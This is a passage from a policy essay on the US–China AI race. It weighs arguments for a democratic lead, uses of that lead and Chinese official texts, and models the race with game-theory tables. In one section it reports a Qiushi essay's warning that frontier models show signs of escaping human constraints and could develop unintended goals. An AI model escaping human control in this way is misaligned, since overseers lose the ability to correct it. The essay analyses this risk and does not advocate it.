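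He would allow autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, under close supervision. His main fear is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button", so a handful could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might help oversee these systems. He also thinks AI companies should publicly promise, for example, not to stockpile military hardware or let individuals use large amounts of compute without having to account for it.

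These limits address the right danger, since they try to keep many people involved in the use of force. But Amodei wants them alongside a lead and doesn't make them a condition for it. He wants to arm democracies now, even though some of the laws that would restrain them don't exist. He also approves of using AI to undermine autocracies from within, and the skills this requires, such as hacking and influencing public opinion, would work just as well at home.

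The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* points out that the US military used Claude partly through Palantir, whose software also helps immigration authorities track down migrants. The article concedes that this doesn't break Amodei's rules, but warns that Anthropic's products could strengthen autocracy at home.

### How healthy American democracy is

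The checks would have to survive in the United States as it is now, and most measures of its democracy show a decline. Freedom House, a US organisation that monitors political rights and civil liberties, scores each country out of 100 by adding up its analysts' answers to 25 questions. The American score fell from 94 for 2010 to 84 for 2024.

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg asks thousands of experts to rate institutions and adjusts statistically for how strict each expert is. Its main index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the government. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* put the United States at 0.57 for 2025, down from about 0.75 a year earlier, and no longer classed it as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years. Its score for elections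 stayed about the same. The largest decline was in Congress's power to restrain the president, one of the checks that a lead in AI would strain most.

Both measures depend on judgement, and experts who dislike a government may score it too low. Andrew Little and Anne Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), looked at more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline in democracy. Their work covers the years before Trump's second term, so it is a reason to be cautious about the size of V-Dem's drop, but not to dismiss the drop.

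Even if the critics of American democracy are right, the United States is still far more democratic than China. Freedom House gives China 9 points out of 100, and V-Dem scores it below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The decline of American democracy makes its checks on power less likely to survive a decisive victory in AI, but China has hardly any such checks to begin with.

### How much it matters who wins

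People who have directly compared an American victory with a Chinese one disagree about how much is at stake. Those who still want the United States to lead can grant that life under a victorious CCP might be fairly comfortable. AI could prevent the worst mistakes of central planning, and a party that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to jail its critics. They most fear the loss of moral progress. A closed party elite would be less likely than an open society to discover that it was treating somebody badly, and a victory could lock in its views for an extremely long time. Taiwan shares much of Chinese culture and is a liberal democracy, which suggests that this danger comes from the party rather than the culture.

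The opposing argument is that AI would change how both countries are governed. If it let one person rule, that person's character would matter more than his nationality, and neither country reliably keeps ruthless people out of power. AI might also remove a pressure that sustains democracy. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites gave ordinary people the vote largely to prevent revolution. If machines did most of the work and the fighting, elites would have much less to fear from strikes and revolts. On this view, an American victory is clearly better only if AI leaves both systems of government roughly as they are, which is unlikely. People who hold this view may still prefer an American victory, but not by enough to justify a race.

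Each side has a weak argument. The hope that a secure dictatorship would relax has little support in history, and China's new law on ethnic unity suggests that governments are tempted to forbid more when enforcement is easier. The argument from character is weak because institutions influence who reaches the top and how long they stay. A bad president with a four-year term and a hostile press can do less harm than an equally bad one who rules for life.

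The two sides mostly disagree about whether American checks would survive. Let k be the chance that they do, given that the United States has gained a decisive advantage. Suppose a democracy with working checks has a 10 percent chance of imposing lasting rule on others, and an American government without them has a 70 percent chance, slightly below the 80 percent in the moderate illustration for an autocracy. Then:

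uD = k × 0.1 + (1 − k) × 0.7

| Chance that the checks survive (k) | Democratic winner (uD) | Gap to an autocratic winner (0.8 − uD) | Reduction in lock-in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.64 | 1.9 percentage points |
| 70% | 0.28 | 0.52 | 1.6 percentage points |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.2 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.7 percentage points |

The last column keeps the other values from the moderate illustration. These numbers are also guesses, and they don't account for which government would take more care to keep its AI under control. But with these values, the fifth premise holds even if one is quite pessimistic about the United States. If American checks on power had only an even chance of surviving, an American victory would still be half as likely as a Chinese one to end in lasting rule over others.

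In the moderate illustration, uD was 0.2, which here requires k to be about 83 percent. That seems too hopeful. Existing checks took seven months to produce two contradictory rulings about one supplier. They would now have to restrain a president or a company with the most powerful technology in history, and the people these checks usually rely on might no longer be needed. A uD of 0.3 or 0.4 is easier to defend, and it reduces the benefit of a democratic lead by about a sixth to a third. The benefit falls further if structural pressure pushes any winner towards domination.

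## How a lead is supposed to prevent lock-in

The sixth premise depends on what the leader does with its lead, because being ahead in AI does not by itself stop a dictatorship. Proponents mention five uses: keeping chips and models from the rival, deterring attacks, bargaining for an agreement, slowing down to make AI safer, and forcing the rival to give up. These uses compete with one another. If a government uses six months of its lead to make AI safer, it has that much less lead left for bargaining with the rival or threatening it.

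| Use of the lead | Size and length it needs | What the rival must do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying chips and models | Control of the supply until powerful AI arrives | Fail to make, smuggle, rent or steal substitutes | The rival builds its own chip industry in time |
| Deterring attack | Enough to defeat an attack, for as long as the rival is hostile | Notice the advantage and believe in it | The rival mistakes deterrence for preparation to attack |
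| Bargaining | Large and visible until the agreement takes effect | Prefer the deal and trust the leader to keep it | The rival refuses or cheats |
| Spending it on safety | Longer than the delay, with a margin | Stay behind, and avoid a disaster of its own | The leader doesn't slow down |
| Coercing or disarming | Decisive | Give in, or be unable to retaliate | The rival has nuclear weapons, or the leader won't attack |

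### Denying chips and models

Denying chips to autocracies is the use of a lead with the longest record. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022. Amodei expects denial to delay autocracies by a few years at most, because after that they will make their own chips. That delay is enough if powerful AI arrives within a year or two, as he thinks it could. If it takes ten years, China may no longer need American chips by then.

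Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* objects that AI technology is too diffuse and changes too fast to contain. That is truer of models and research methods than of advanced chips, which depend on a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. But restricting chips requires all five governments to keep cooperating, and each has companies that lose sales as a result.

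Even successful denial only buys time for the other uses of a lead and can't replace them.

### Deterring attack

A lead doesn't have to be decisive to deter a rival. A government thinking of invading Taiwan, for example, would be deterred if it expected AI-run defences to defeat the invasion. But the rival must know about the advantage, so secrecy weakens deterrence. A country can't just display a model as it would a missile. It has to demonstrate what the model can do, which puts the lead at risk. OpenAI's release of o1, for example, showed competitors what was possible and where to put their effort.

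The rival must also believe that the leader only wants to defend itself. AI Prospects' *Coercive Cooperation* argues that when nobody can judge what AI will make possible, seeking peace through strength looks the same in practice as seeking the ability to attack. A rival that fears an attack may try sabotage or war before the lead grows. Even successful deterrence does nothing to stop repression inside the rival's borders.

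### Amodei's carrot and stick

Amodei's coalition plan combines denial, deterrence and bargaining. In the 2024 version, quoted by Mateusz, the democracies need a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one". They would use military superiority as a threat and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supports the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become more isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain.

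Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) describes the coalition in more detail. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate safety rules, speed up the spread of new medicines and other benefits, and defend one another with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit other countries that met its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but if it doesn't, he expects the coalition to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that remain committed to repression.

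The plan is most convincing for countries that have no advanced AI of their own. A government in Indonesia or Brazil would gain a lot from joining, and staying out would become worse as more of its trading partners joined. The offer is worth least to China, the country the plan most needs to persuade. China already has good models and a huge domestic market. Amodei promises that every member will keep full authority over its own affairs, but members must also give up AI-powered repression, which the CCP may consider essential to its survival.

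Amodei models the offer to share AI's benefits on Atoms for Peace, the programme President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. The programme helped to create the international inspection system, but some of the technology was used for purposes other than those intended. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. AI may be safer to share in this respect, as long as members rent access to it rather than own the chips.

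The plan would also help Anthropic's business. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have examined the commercial interests behind the essay.

### Bargaining for an agreement

Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win, because he thinks an earlier treaty would be unstable. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a secret programme to build a few more would have changed little. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win by secretly breaking the agreement.

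*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) supports part of this reasoning with a mathematical model of companies that agree to limit their pace. In the model, a company is more tempted to break the agreement when its rival takes longer to respond, because it can build a larger lead in the meantime. This suggests that better monitoring would make cheating less attractive by shortening the delay.

Waiting until victory is certain brings back the commitment problem, this time with the United States making the unenforceable promise. Suppose China's leaders think their regime has a 60 percent chance of surviving if they keep competing. They will probably reject a deal they think gives it only a 50 percent chance, however generous the economic benefits. As the United States pulls further ahead, the regime's chance of surviving without a deal may fall to 30 percent. But China's leaders may also trust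 the deal less, since the United States would have less to fear from breaking it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make such a promise believable. It divides the commitment problem in two. In a *power shift*, an aggressive government makes the promise, waits until it has overwhelming power, and then breaks it. In a *type shift*, a sincere president is replaced by a successor with different aims.

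Public promises work partly because breaking them damages a government's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. They suggest measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow. More speculative measures would make it hard or impossible for the United States to threaten another country's survival.

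They are more hopeful if the rival is unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy other governments. A modest increase in trust might then be enough to prevent a war. This counts against Aschenbrenner's timing, because an American promise is easiest to believe while the outcome is still uncertain, and he would have the United States make it when it is hardest to believe.

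### Spending the lead on safety

Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" of about two years is partly meant to give the leader spare time. In *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the leader could give up part of the lead, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were safe. It could also move a large share of its compute from making AI more capable to making it controllable. On a smaller scale, Amodei also thinks democracies could use the time they gain from chip controls to build powerful AI more carefully.

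A pause uses up more of the lead if the rival can copy the leader's discoveries. If those discoveries leak, the rival can close the gap by one month for each month of the pause until it catches up, and must then make its own. If they stay secret, the rival must make its own from the start. The table shows the effect of a six-month pause, using the earlier estimate that a country with a seventh of the leader's compute finds better algorithms at about 38 percent of the leader's pace.

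| Lead before the pause | Lead afterwards if discoveries leak | Lead afterwards if they stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None: the rival is about 1 month ahead | 2 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 24 months | 18 months | 22 months |

These figures are rough, partly because the rival could also add chips during the pause. If they are about right, a six-month pause could put China ahead given today's gap of about four months, unless American companies protected their secrets far better. With Anthropic's target lead of 12 to 24 months, the United States would still be ahead after the pause, even without better security.

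A leader that has time to slow down may not do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, is a rare case of a developer stating in advance what it would do. In the April 2026 version, Anthropic promises that if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise holds only while the company believes it has a significant lead.

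The condition is new. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that earlier versions of the policy implied that Anthropic would pause whenever it couldn't keep the risks acceptable, although a footnote allowed exceptions. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

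This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that developers need a lead before they will slow down. But it exposes a gap in his argument, because Anthropic's promise depends on its lead over every competitor, including American ones. If another American company is one month behind Anthropic, the promise doesn't apply, even if China is two years behind. Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, which is hard to get when companies hide their best systems. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to hold back together.

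A law binding all American companies could solve part of this problem, and Amodei wants one. His June proposal would require outside testing of the most powerful models and let the government block the release of dangerous ones. However, blocking releases wouldn't stop companies from using AI internally to build better AI, which a pause during an intelligence explosion would have to do.

Governments may not want to slow down either. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. A large lead reduces the fear of falling behind, but it also gives the leader more to protect. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes delaying regulation as a bet that a country can "win first and tidy up later". The bet works only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. If rivals keep catching up,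 governments will always have another reason to delay regulation.

Some precautions may need hardly any lead. Astral Codex Ten argues that safety measures affect the race with China so little that it isn't clear whether they help or hurt. That may be true of tests and reports, but it is much harder to believe of a six-month pause while AI is improving faster than ever.

The leader's caution also doesn't make the follower cautious. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development. A game is weak evidence about governments, but the result is worrying for a plan that keeps China one or two years behind. Anthropic says that as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations. If one of these companies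 lost control of a powerful system, American caution might not protect anyone. A leader that used its extra time to develop safety methods would therefore have good reason to share them with its rivals.

### Coercing or disarming the rival

The leader could also try to end the competition by force. Against China this would require a decisive advantage, including some way around its nuclear weapons. The least violent option would be a cyberattack that disables China's AI projects. Mateusz compares this with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Stuxnet took years to prepare, partly because the attackers had to learn exactly how the target worked and get the worm inside. China has more and better-educated technical staff than Iran, and it would expect an attack.

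AI has become much better at hacking since Mateusz wrote in 2025, so a cyberattack might no longer take years to prepare. But Iran repaired the damage and continued its programme, and China could do the same. The leader would then have to attack a nuclear-armed country each time it rebuilt.

### What happens when the lead runs out?

Mateusz's most important criticism is that advocates of racing explain how to get ahead but offer no convincing way for the competition to end. If China can catch up, the United States has only a short time to turn its lead into something lasting. It can try to renew the lead indefinitely, or it can use force, which it has declined to do against nuclear rivals in the past. Renewal is less likely to succeed the longer it must continue. For example, a 90 percent chance of keeping the lead each year gives about a 35 percent chance of keeping it for ten years.

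Mateusz considers whether advocates have a secret plan for coercion. He doubts it, because people hiding such a plan would be unlikely to call publicly for a new Manhattan Project.

The criticism is slightly unfair to Amodei and Aschenbrenner, who both describe an ending. In Amodei's, rival states join the coalition, and in Aschenbrenner's, they accept limits on dangerous AI. Neither explains well how to reach that ending if China refuses. Amodei's fallback is containment, which means renewing the lead for as long as the Chinese government lasts.

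The best reply is that a temporary lead is enough if it produces something that lasts after the lead ends. The leader might use a year or two to build strong defences, establish safety rules that other countries want to keep, or reach an agreement that both sides can check. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead to gain time and leverage, and also developing technology to verify agreements between countries that don't trust each other. Patell and Guest similarly suggest that promises of restraint may need to last only until the rival catches up or finds another source of strength.

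Aschenbrenner's precedent for an agreement is nuclear nonproliferation, in which countries gave up the bomb in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. But the United States negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 together with the Soviet Union, long after losing its monopoly. The treaty helped keep the bomb from other countries but did not limit the Soviet arsenal. When the United States had a monopoly, Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan. The first treaty limiting the two countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Pressure helped in the 1980s, when NATO put new missiles in Europe and the two sides later agreed to scrap that class of missile. But NATO was responding to Soviet missiles already in place and did not have overwhelming superiority. The nuclear record therefore supports bargaining from strength, but not the claim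 that an agreement needs a large lead.

Ending the competition by winning it would also require much of what an agreement requires. After reaching powerful AI first, the United States would still have to contain China's AI, keeping it permanently below certain levels of ability. If a Chinese system had even a small chance of disrupting American control over nuclear weapons, a better American system would not remove the danger. The United States would also have to verify that China had stopped. Otherwise, China might secretly overtake it or lose control of a system while trying to catch up. Methods for confirming that a country is not developing powerful AI are still immature.

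Verification would be hard even after a victory. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had sweeping powers to search the country, and Iraq got rid of its chemical and biological weapons. The United States still didn't believe the weapons were gone, and invaded in 2003. AI could be harder to check than chemical weapons, because the same data centre can run a hospital's software one day and train a dangerous model the next.

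A victor could demand to inspect only its rival, while an agreement between equals would also open American data centres to Chinese inspectors. Many American officials would find that hard to accept. But China has reasons to want limits on American AI, and it is more likely to admit inspectors if it can send some too. If both sides can accept inspections, the United States doesn't have to win before proposing them. Otherwise, it would still have a rival it can't trust or check even after winning.

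## The same fear on both sides

A Chinese official could argue, in almost the same way as American advocates of a lead, that a hostile power may be the first to build AI that gives it a decisive advantage, make its dominance permanent and then change China's government. If leaders in both countries believe this about each other, both may race out of fear, even if neither plans to attack.

### The argument as Beijing could make it

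Swapping the two countries makes some of the seven premises easier to believe and others harder.

| Premise | Beijing's version | Compared with the American version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States could be first | Stronger, because American companies already lead in models and chips |
| 2 | Being first would be decisive | Stronger, because China's nuclear arsenal is smaller and depends more on land-based missiles |
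| 3 | The winner would make its rule at home permanent | Of little concern to Beijing |
| 4 | The United States would impose its terms on China | Stronger in one respect, because Washington has tried to replace dozens of foreign governments |
| 5 | China would act differently if it won | Weaker, because no Chinese court or election could hold the party to its promises |
| 6 | Catching up would prevent an American victory | Easier, because a country that only wants to avoid defeat needs parity rather than a lead |
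| 7 | Catching up adds less risk than it removes | Similar, because haste is dangerous in either country |

The two arguments are not morally equal. Americans who fear a Chinese victory worry that many people would lose their freedom, while Chinese leaders would be defending their own hold on power, which many Chinese people never got to vote on. But a government that expects to be overthrown will behave much the same way whether or not it deserves to survive.

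### What Chinese texts show

The parts of this argument appear in separate Chinese texts, so attributing all of it to China's leaders takes some inference. The evidence is strongest that they fear for the regime, because some of it comes from documents the party didn't write for foreigners. Document No. 9, an internal party circular from 2013 that later leaked, lists constitutional democracy, civil society and a free press among the dangers facing the party, and accuses hostile Western forces of promoting them. In leaked excerpts from a speech in December 2012, Xi Jinping asked why the Soviet Communist Party had collapsed and complained that nobody in it had been man enough to resist. The "eternal 1991" that Amodei hopes for is therefore close to the outcome Xi fears most.

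Chinese officials also complain openly about American power over technology. The foreign ministry's *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023) accuses Washington of stirring up revolutions abroad and of using its control of advanced technology to hold other countries back. In October 2023 China published its *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs and social systems. It also opposes exclusive groups that stop other countries from developing AI, and Amodei's coalition would look like such a group to countries outside it.

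The newer texts are milder than the American ones. In the Chinese-language essay *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, Zhou Li (2026) writes that the United States treats AI as a tool of national security and hopes to consolidate its advantage with $500 billion of new computing capacity. He also cites foreign reports that American forces used generative AI to select targets in operations against Iran. But much of the essay is confident. Zhou lists recent Chinese models that matched or beat American ones on particular tests and concludes that the gap is narrowing.

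The most authoritative recent text is *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026), published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan blames "individual countries" for repeatedly imposing export controls, forming small clubs outside the United Nations and trying to impose a single set of values. Qing Yuan doesn't name these countries, and doesn't mention permanent American dominance or a change of government in Beijing. The essay presents American policy as unfair and damaging to trust, a much milder complaint than Aschenbrenner's claim that the free world's survival is at stake.

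Chinese leaders may be more afraid than they say in public, since a party that wants to look strong has reason not to admit that a foreign AI could overthrow it. They also have reason to exaggerate their fears, because complaints about hegemony appeal to poorer countries that have little AI of their own. The public record is good evidence that Beijing fears containment and foreign interference, but much weaker evidence that it expects superintelligence to settle the rivalry for good.

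### Fear of the United States and fear of AI

The *Qiushi* essay also expresses a fear unrelated to Washington. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people didn't intend and might even threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

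Chinese leaders who mainly fear the United States will want to speed up, while those who mainly fear AI will want everyone to slow down, including themselves. Qing Yuan argues that mistrust between the great powers has blocked cooperation on military AI and on joint risk assessment. If that is right, American pressure makes it harder for Beijing to act on its fear of AI.

But the essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and building trust from there, rather than slowing down. That would be sensible if AI were advancing slowly, but it hardly suits a danger that could arrive suddenly. Some readers also take the essay as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

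Xi raised the same two concerns with Trump in person at their September summit in Washington. He said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", and that AI must stay under human control, according to the official record from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Neither president wanted to slow down, however. Both had rebuffed calls to do so from people inside the American technology industry, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

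Leaders of Chinese companies may feel less of the worry expressed in the party journal. Jacquesthibs has the impression that they have begun to believe in human-level AI but not in anything far beyond it. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to train itself entirely, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". People who expect powerful AI but not superintelligence have good reason to compete and less reason to fear losing control.

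### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, is the classic account of how fear alone can set states against each other. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe. The other state responds in kind, and both may end up in more danger than before. Jervis argued that how bad this gets depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

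| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States can't tell offence from defence | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states must arm to attack | A security dilemma, but states can be safe without threatening each other much |
| States can tell offence from defence | No dilemma, but an aggressor may still attack, and its preparations give warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states can simply build defences |

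A fortress shows why the second condition matters. It can't be used to invade, so a country that builds one becomes safer without alarming its neighbours. The first condition depends on what leaders believe as well as on the weapons. In 1914, European generals rushed to mobilise because they expected whoever attacked first to win quickly, but machine guns and trenches held their armies in place for years.

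Whether AI favours attack probably depends on the kind of weapon. A hacker needs to find only one flaw, and defenders then have to fix every computer that has it. But defenders can use the same AI to find flaws in their own software before they release it, so the advantage may move to them over time. Nuclear deterrence works like a strong defence, because a country that can retaliate doesn't have to win a battle to be safe. A lead of a few months in AI probably wouldn't be enough to overcome it, in which case the United States and China can both be fairly safe at the same time.

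Governments could undo that safety by believing the second premise, even if it is false. Anyone who thinks a small lead in AI is decisive also thinks that attack has an enormous advantage, because the side that moves first would win everything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a country that believes a rival can locate its nuclear weapons. Even if the belief is wrong, the country might prepare to launch them sooner, which could weaken deterrence.

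States mostly can't tell offensive AI from defensive AI. The same model can find software flaws to fix or to exploit, and a data centre that passes an inspection in January could be training a dangerous system in March.

Some measures are more clearly defensive. Protecting power stations from hackers or stockpiling vaccines threatens nobody, and a country could reassure its rivals by letting foreign inspectors count its chips. The policies that advocates of a lead prefer are more ambiguous. Export controls would be as useful to a country planning to dominate China as to one that only wanted to protect itself. Tighter security at AI companies would prevent theft, but it would also hide any preparations for an attack. Amodei's proposal to undermine autocracies from within is unambiguous, and Beijing can reasonably call it an offensive policy.

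AI therefore belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive postures can't be told apart. Whether offense or defense has the advantage depends mainly on nuclear deterrence and on what leaders believe about small leads.

The theory applies only to states that would both be content to leave each other alone, a limit Jervis had discussed two years earlier in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. If one state wants to dominate the other, reassurance only gives it more time, and the threatened state is right to arm. Scholars who think Beijing has limited aims should therefore worry more about a spiral of fear, and those who think its aims grow with its power should worry more about weakness. Taiwan makes Beijing's aims harder to judge, because China considers taking the island a defence of its own territory, while the people who live there would call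 it an attack.

### Two ways to model the race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the proponents' view as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. These are the payoffs for your side.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4 | 2 |

Both sides therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. To get the better result, they need something from outside the game, such as a treaty with inspections.

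Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then account for risks such as misaligned AI, misuse and preventive war by lowering each side's payoff when both race from 2 to 1. This doesn't change either side's choice, because 1 is still better than the 0 it gets by letting its rival win. The choice would change only if a race between the two were worse than letting the rival win. They acknowledge that human extinction might be that bad, and they leave open whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will.

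Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argued in March 2026 that the situation may be more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, your country and a rival can each rush to build superintelligence. If your country builds it and the rival doesn't, there is a 50 percent chance of extinction, and otherwise your country leads the world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither country rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10 percent, and the resulting order is somewhere between yours and the rival's.

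Carlsmith doesn't put values on the outcomes, but a calculation on his numbers shows how much depends on them. Let an order led by your own side be worth 1, an order led by the rival v, and extinction 0. Suppose the order that emerges when nobody rushes is exactly midway, at (1 + v) ÷ 2. If the rival holds back, then:

value of holding back = 0.9 × (1 + v) ÷ 2 = 0.45 × (1 + v)

value of rushing = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

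Holding back is better when 0.45 × (1 + v) is more than 0.5, which means v is above about 0.11. Rushing is better only if you think the rival's victory would be less than about a ninth as good as your own.

If the rival rushes, holding back is worth only 0.4v. Carlsmith leaves open what happens when both countries rush. The table assumes that each is then equally likely to be first and that the risk of extinction depends only on which one is first, so rushing is worth 0.25 + 0.2v. The last column shows how likely the rival must be to hold back before you should do so too.

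| Value of the rival's order (v) | Both hold back | Only you rush | Only the rival rushes | Both rush | Chance of rival restraint you need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | Rushing is always better |
| 0.1 | 0.495 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.27 | Rushing is always better |
| 0.3 | 0.585 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 46% |
| 0.7 | 0.765 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 29% |

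In the last three rows, you should hold back if the rival holds back and rush if the rival rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau that Jervis also uses. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Each hunter prefers to stay if the others do, but one who expects the others to leave will go after a hare first. As Carlsmith notes, predictions in such a game can be self-fulfilling, because a country that announces that its rival will certainly race gives the rival a reason to race.

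Rushing is a side's best choice whatever its rival does only if that side sees the rival's victory as disastrous. Some advocates of a lead do, since they regard a permanent global dictatorship as nearly as bad as extinction, or worse. Chinese leaders might also put v close to zero if they expect an American victory to end the party's rule, and perhaps their own freedom. They would then rush even if they were sure that the Americans would hold back, and the Americans, seeing this, would rush as well.

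American policy can therefore change China's incentive to race by changing what its leaders expect if they lose. Aschenbrenner's guarantee of non-interference raises v, the value they place on losing, if they believe it. A coalition that promises to undermine their government lowers it. The party thus has more reason to race the more the Chinese people stand to gain from an American victory.

The result also depends on Carlsmith's high estimates of risk. If rushing alone carried a 20 percent chance of extinction instead of 50, and holding back still carried 10, holding back would be better only when v was above about 0.78. Few American officials value a Chinese world order that highly. People who think AI is fairly safe will therefore find a race hard to avoid even if they don't think very badly of China.

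Carlsmith adds that real governments may misjudge the odds. A leader who doesn't believe AI could escape human control will rush no matter what the other side does, and will see no point in an agreement to slow down. The example also treats each country as a single player, although several companies in each are racing one another.

### Does each side react to the other?

In the clearest recent case of action and reaction, the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools to China on 2 December 2024. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. New American AI can also provoke a response without any action by the US government. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the hacking abilities of models like Anthropic's Mythos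 worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on AI technology. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, along with others in medicine and solar power. According to a Chinese magazine article by Rong Zhihui (2026), it restricts a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of several conditions, such as being trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations or ranking among the ten most capable in the world. The Biden administration used the same 10²⁶ threshold in its short-lived January 2025 controls on exporting model weights. The Chinese draft exempts technology that developers have already published, so it wouldn't affect open-weight models like Kimi K3.

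The motives for the draft are mixed. Rong traces it partly to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. The commerce ministry also said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as the use of AI to write malicious software. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) calls the revision routine and not aimed at any particular country. But analysts in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) say that China now has core technologies of its own and must keep them from leaving the country, the same argument American officials make for their controls.

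The trade expert Wendy Cutler warned that the United States might soon retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Washington tightened its rules a month later. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that under a new rule, data centres abroad need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires licences for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It closes much of the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they couldn't buy.

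This probably wasn't retaliation, though it looks like it. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), calls the rule "long-awaited" and connects it to a scandal at Nvidia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive. That executive used to lead a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

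Both governments therefore had domestic reasons for what they did. That is only partly reassuring, because officials in Beijing have to plan for an American rule whatever its cause, and they may not believe the cause was domestic. The United States announced the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, then formally published it and put it into effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen.

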